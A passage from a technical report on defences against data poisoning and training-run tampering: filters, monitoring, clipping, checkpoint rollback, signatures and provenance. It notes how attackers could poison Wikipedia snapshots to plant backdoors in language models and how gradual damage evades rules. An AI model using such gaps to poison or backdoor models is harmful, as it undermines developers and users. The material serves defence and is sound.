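*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids loose ranges by writing the whole training run and all permitted attacks as one optimisation problem. An exact solution gives the worst damage these attacks can do, so if a guarantee exists, the method finds it. It also works for standard training without modifications. But the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the method is probably practical only for small models and short runs.

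### What a developer may not have

Outlier filters work best when the developer has some data that the attacker can't alter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies filters built from a clean starting set. The attacker may know the filter's rule but can't move the class centres it uses. The clean set can be small, since an average over 1,000 examples is typically off by only about 3% of the spread of the data. A much larger trusted set reduces the need for the suspect data. In the experiments by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, a network trained on only 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images was already 82.6% accurate.

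A developer using trimmed losses or the practical version of Sever needs to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned. In the Enron tests, the researchers added the poison themselves and set the number of emails to remove accordingly. A developer who guesses too low leaves poison in the data, and one who guesses too high throws away unusual but genuine examples. Trying several values and comparing the resulting models would help only if the developer had a clean test set.

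Voting requires many models, though it works without a clean set or an estimate of the poison. Training the models can be practical because each one sees little data, but the developer has to run all of them for every input. This quickly becomes unrealistic with large language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number used in the backdoor experiments, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on no more than about 0.2% of the text.

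## Defences that protect the training run and the stored model

Data filters miss some poisoned examples, and they don't protect against an intruder who changes the training code or the finished model. Developers therefore also need to detect failing runs, undo the damage, and control who can change their files.

### Watching the run

Developers of large models usually record the training loss and the length of the gradient as they train, and test the model on held-out examples from time to time. Different failures leave different traces:

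| Failure | Training loss | Gradient | Accuracy on a clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Rises and stays high | Usually grows | Falls |
| Stall, because false gradients cancel the honest ones | Flat and high | Average near zero | Doesn't improve |
| Stall, because the step size is far too small | Almost flat | Normal length | Hardly improves |
| Planted cue | Falls close to zero | Shrinks | Stays near chance level |
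| A few percent of computed poison | Falls much as usual | Normal length | Lower than expected |

The training loss is enough to detect divergence and often a stall, but a planted cue makes the loss look better than it should. Only the clean test set shows a problem in every row. The developer has to get that set from a source the attacker can't reach and protect it afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries warn that a comparison "would be invalid if this reference data were also poisoned".

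The test set also has to be fairly large. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, a test on 1,000 examples is typically off by about one percentage point, and a test on 10,000 by about 0.3. A loss of 0.1 points between one test and the next is therefore too small to detect. After 20 such losses the model is two points worse, which the developer could detect with the larger test set by comparing the latest result with the first one, not just the previous one.

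### Innocent faults that look like attacks

Large training runs often have loss spikes even when nobody has attacked them. The loss jumps within a few steps and then usually comes down again. According to *COPUS* (2026), a study of how to choose batch sizes, Google's language model PaLM had about 20 spikes. Its developers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had set it off. The developers of Meta's language model OPT dealt with similar trouble by lowering the learning rate before they restarted.

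*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the language model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and can push test scores down to almost random levels. An availability attacker would want to cause that kind of drop.

Researchers have found several causes of spikes other than attacks. In the COPUS experiments, many spikes occurred when the batch size and learning rate increased together. Adam's running average of squared gradients took a few steps to catch up, so the updates were briefly too large. *Spike No More* (2023) attributes spikes to gradients that grow as they pass through the network's layers. Its experiments prevented them by combining small starting weights with larger values in the lists of numbers that represent each token.

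*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level, measured over 1,000 steps, and returning the optimiser to an earlier state. The spikes still came back later, which suggests that the cause lay in the parameters and the optimiser's stored averages rather than in the skipped batches.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of six open language models normally resumed training from the latest checkpoint after a failure, but went back further 40 times. In one run, the loss jumped from 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555, and the problem recurred until they went back to step 196,000. A loss of 18 is much worse than the loss of about 12.4 that comes from guessing evenly among the 250,624 tokens most of these models use.

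Rolling back the run and skipping some data is a reasonable response whether or not there is an attacker. However, Ling's developers put the skipped data back into later batches at random, which avoids wasting good data but would also return any poison to the run.

A developer can test whether the data caused a loss spike by restarting from the same checkpoint with different data. If the loss spikes again, the original data probably wasn't the cause. If it doesn't, the original data is worth inspecting, although the change may only have postponed the spike.

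*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, gives a simpler rule. It says that abrupt changes in a working model's performance are more likely to come from an attacker, and slow changes from drift, in which the model's inputs gradually become different from its training data. This may be useful for a model already in service, but it's a poor guide to training runs, where abrupt changes are common and often have innocent causes. An attacker who knows the rule can also make the damage gradual.

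### Clipping gradients

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit c without changing its direction:

clipped gradient = g · min(1, c / length of g)

Its main use is to prevent divergence. How well it works against an attacker depends on whether the developer clips before or after averaging. Suppose 99 honest participants each send a gradient of 1, an attacker sends −10,099, and the limit is 1:

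| Method | Gradient used for the update |
|---|---|
| No clipping | −100 |
| Average first, then clip | −1 |
| Clip each gradient, then average | 0.98 |

Developers of large models commonly average the gradients before clipping. This keeps a single step from wrecking the parameters, but in the example the update still goes in the wrong direction. Clipping each gradient before averaging removes nearly all of the attacker's influence. In ordinary training, where the gradients come from training examples instead of participants, clipping each one takes more computation or memory because the software has to handle them separately.

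Clipping each gradient also reduces the influence of unusual but genuine examples. Vassilev and colleagues write that clipping and differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, usually lower accuracy and "do not provide complete mitigation" when participants send false gradients. Clipping can't restart a run that has stalled because its gradients are too small. It also doesn't prevent a slow loss of accuracy caused by gradients of normal length, such as the small shifts that got past Multi-Krum.

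### Stopping early

With early stopping, the developer ends a training run when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving, for example after five tests in a row without a gain, and keeps the best version of the model. This works well against damage that appears late in training. Networks tend to learn the real pattern before they memorise wrong labels, and if a run diverges after a good start, the developer still has a usable model.

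Early stopping doesn't help against a planted cue, because the network learns the cue first, so there is no good early version to keep. It also doesn't fix a stalled training run, though it does save the developer from paying for more useless steps.

A developer may also stop a slow run that is still improving. With Adam and 20% poison in each batch, for example, the small network described earlier took 34 epochs to reach its best accuracy, so stopping after ten would have given a worse model.

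### Going back to a checkpoint

To resume a run properly, developers need a checkpoint that includes the parameters, the optimiser's running averages, the current learning rate and the position in the training data. Checkpoints take up a lot of space. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model occupy 758 GB, and its developers published 68 checkpoints, which would fill about 52 TB if each were that size.

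Restoring an earlier checkpoint can undo divergence, and it can undo a slow loss of accuracy if a checkpoint survives from before the damage began. It can't fix a stall caused by bad starting weights, because every checkpoint comes from training that began with those weights.

Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and finds a fault at step 80,000. Its records show that poisoned data entered the run at step 52,000. The team should then:

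1. Stop the run and keep the damaged checkpoints for investigation.
2. Remove the poisoned data, including any that the run hasn't reached yet.
3. Resume from step 50,000, the last checkpoint before the poison.
4. Repeat the 30,000 steps up to step 80,000, testing on clean data along the way.

Resuming from step 75,000 would save time, but that checkpoint already reflects 23,000 steps of training on poisoned data. If the team skips the second step and leaves the poison in the data, the run will reach it again at step 52,000. At ten seconds per step, the repeated part takes about three and a half days, whereas starting from zero would take more than nine days to get back to step 80,000.

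The team also has to keep old checkpoints long enough. If it had kept only the latest five to save space, the oldest would be from step 60,000, and none of them would be clean.

Without records, the team could test the 16 stored checkpoints, halving the range each time to find the first visibly damaged one in about four tests. But the poison may take thousands of steps to have a visible effect, so if damage first shows at step 60,000, the checkpoint from step 55,000 could already be poisoned even though it looks fine. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which starts from a fault in the finished model and traces it to the training examples responsible.

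Researchers developed "machine unlearning" to remove a person's data from a trained model on request. The exact method, retraining without that data either from scratch or from a checkpoint, is the same operation as in the example. Approximate methods adjust the parameters directly and take less computation, but they give a weaker guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

In the example, the poison arrived partway through training. But developers often shuffle a dataset before training on it, which spreads any poison already in it over the whole run. No checkpoint is clean in that case, except perhaps a very early one.

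### What a signature proves

An intruder could also alter the checkpoints or the finished model. A developer can detect this by recording the original file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, and comparing it with the hash of the current file. Changing even one weight from 0.8 to −0.8 produces a completely different hash.

An intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature prevents this by combining the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but making a new one requires the key.

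A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this file, but not that the model works. If an attacker poisons the data before training, the developer may train a bad model and sign it, and every later signature check will succeed. The Australian agency and its partners note that such a check on a dataset "only verifies integrity against the source" and doesn't cover changes made before publication. A signature is also worthless if the attacker has stolen the key.

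The signature has to cover everything the model needs to run. *Development-time threats*, by the security nonprofit OWASP, points out that a model comes with other files, such as its settings and the code that runs it, and that changing any of them could make the model worse. OWASP says there is no standard yet for signing all of these together, though work on one has begun.

Hashes let a developer detect web images that have been replaced since a collection was compiled. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put different pictures there. The NSA and its partners say this could cost as little as $60 for one collection. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the developer can discard every download that doesn't match.

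Hashes don't help when the data was poisoned before it was hashed. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made and leave editors no time to correct them. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. That would be about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set. This is far too little to make a language model useless, but it might be enough to plant a backdoor.

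### Who can change what

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping them in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. Every revision of the data "should be signed by the person who made the change". Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, "abort the training" and audit the whole database.

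Such records don't show whether the data is good, but they make recovery much easier. In the example above, the team learned from them that the poison arrived at step 52,000, and could also use them to identify other data from the same supplier.

Access control limits what an intruder or a dishonest employee can change. In a discussion draft, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline a unique identity and access to only the datasets, model files and computers it needs. If a program has permission only to read the training data, an attacker who takes over the program can't use it to alter the data.

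OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to the instructions, reward functions and settings of AI agents. The same separation makes sense for training code, given that ByteDance accused one of its own interns of tampering with a project. A reviewer would probably notice a plus sign where the update rule needs a minus, but a tenfold increase in the learning rate is harder to judge because developers often have good reasons to change it.

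NIST warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and says developers should record the architecture and the data pipeline as part of a system's approved configuration. Comparing a run with that record would reveal an unapproved change but would not show whether an approved change was harmful. Vassilev and colleagues say that defending against attackers who control the training code or its settings "remains challenging". Methods used to prove other programs correct might help, but randomness in training makes them harder to apply.

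Backups need separate protection, since an intruder who can overwrite a model may be able to overwrite its backup too. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, earlier guidance led by the NSA, recommends storing backups where nobody can change them. The Australian agency and its partners also advise organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved, so that people know which one to restore.

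### Protecting the copy in memory

Checking a file's signature doesn't protect the copy of the model running in memory. The simplest precaution against bit flips is to turn on error correction, although two flips in one block can still stop the processor, as in the GPUThor attack. Renting a whole machine keeps other customers' programs off it, which removes the usual route for this attack.

A developer can also run a few inputs with known answers every hour and reload the signed file if the answers change. This is harder during training, because the parameters are supposed to change and any checkpoint saved after a bit flip will include the damage.

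### How far official guidance goes

Most official guidance on these defences is advisory. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary and recommends protecting datasets after cleaning with "provenance and integrity attestation". The Australian agency and its partners updated their guidance in March 2026. They tell organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to test models at the start and periodically afterwards.

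NIST's newer documents are still drafts. The January 2026 draft includes a clear rule for availability attacks: organisations shouldn't deploy a model that falls short of the quality metrics they have set. This protects users only if the organisation chooses the right metrics. NIST planned to release a fuller version for comment by June 2026. In October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as its latest text. The main recent change was the name, after an executive order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

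A separate draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to the National Law Review, it calls for organisations to check the origin and integrity of training data as carefully as they check software and hardware. It also calls for protected, regularly tested backups of important AI assets, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*. Without such tests, a team may not discover until an attack that it can't restore a checkpoint.

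### Which defence for which attack

The table lists the defences that a developer might try first against each attack, and what can still get past them.

| Attack | Defences | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | More clean data, early stopping | Very high flip rates |
| Computed poison | Data filters, a clean test set | Poison designed to pass the filters |
| Planted cues | A clean test set, adversarial training | Cues designed to survive adversarial training |
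| False gradients | Robust aggregation, clipping each gradient | Small shifts in many parameters |
| Harmful order of examples | Access control, reviewed data-loading code | Tampering with the operating system or disk |
| Altered training code or settings | Separate reviewers, signed code | Changes that look like ordinary tuning |
| Altered parameters or architecture | Signature checks, a protected backup | An insider who can sign models |
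| Bit flips in memory | Error correction, unshared machines | Several flips in one block |
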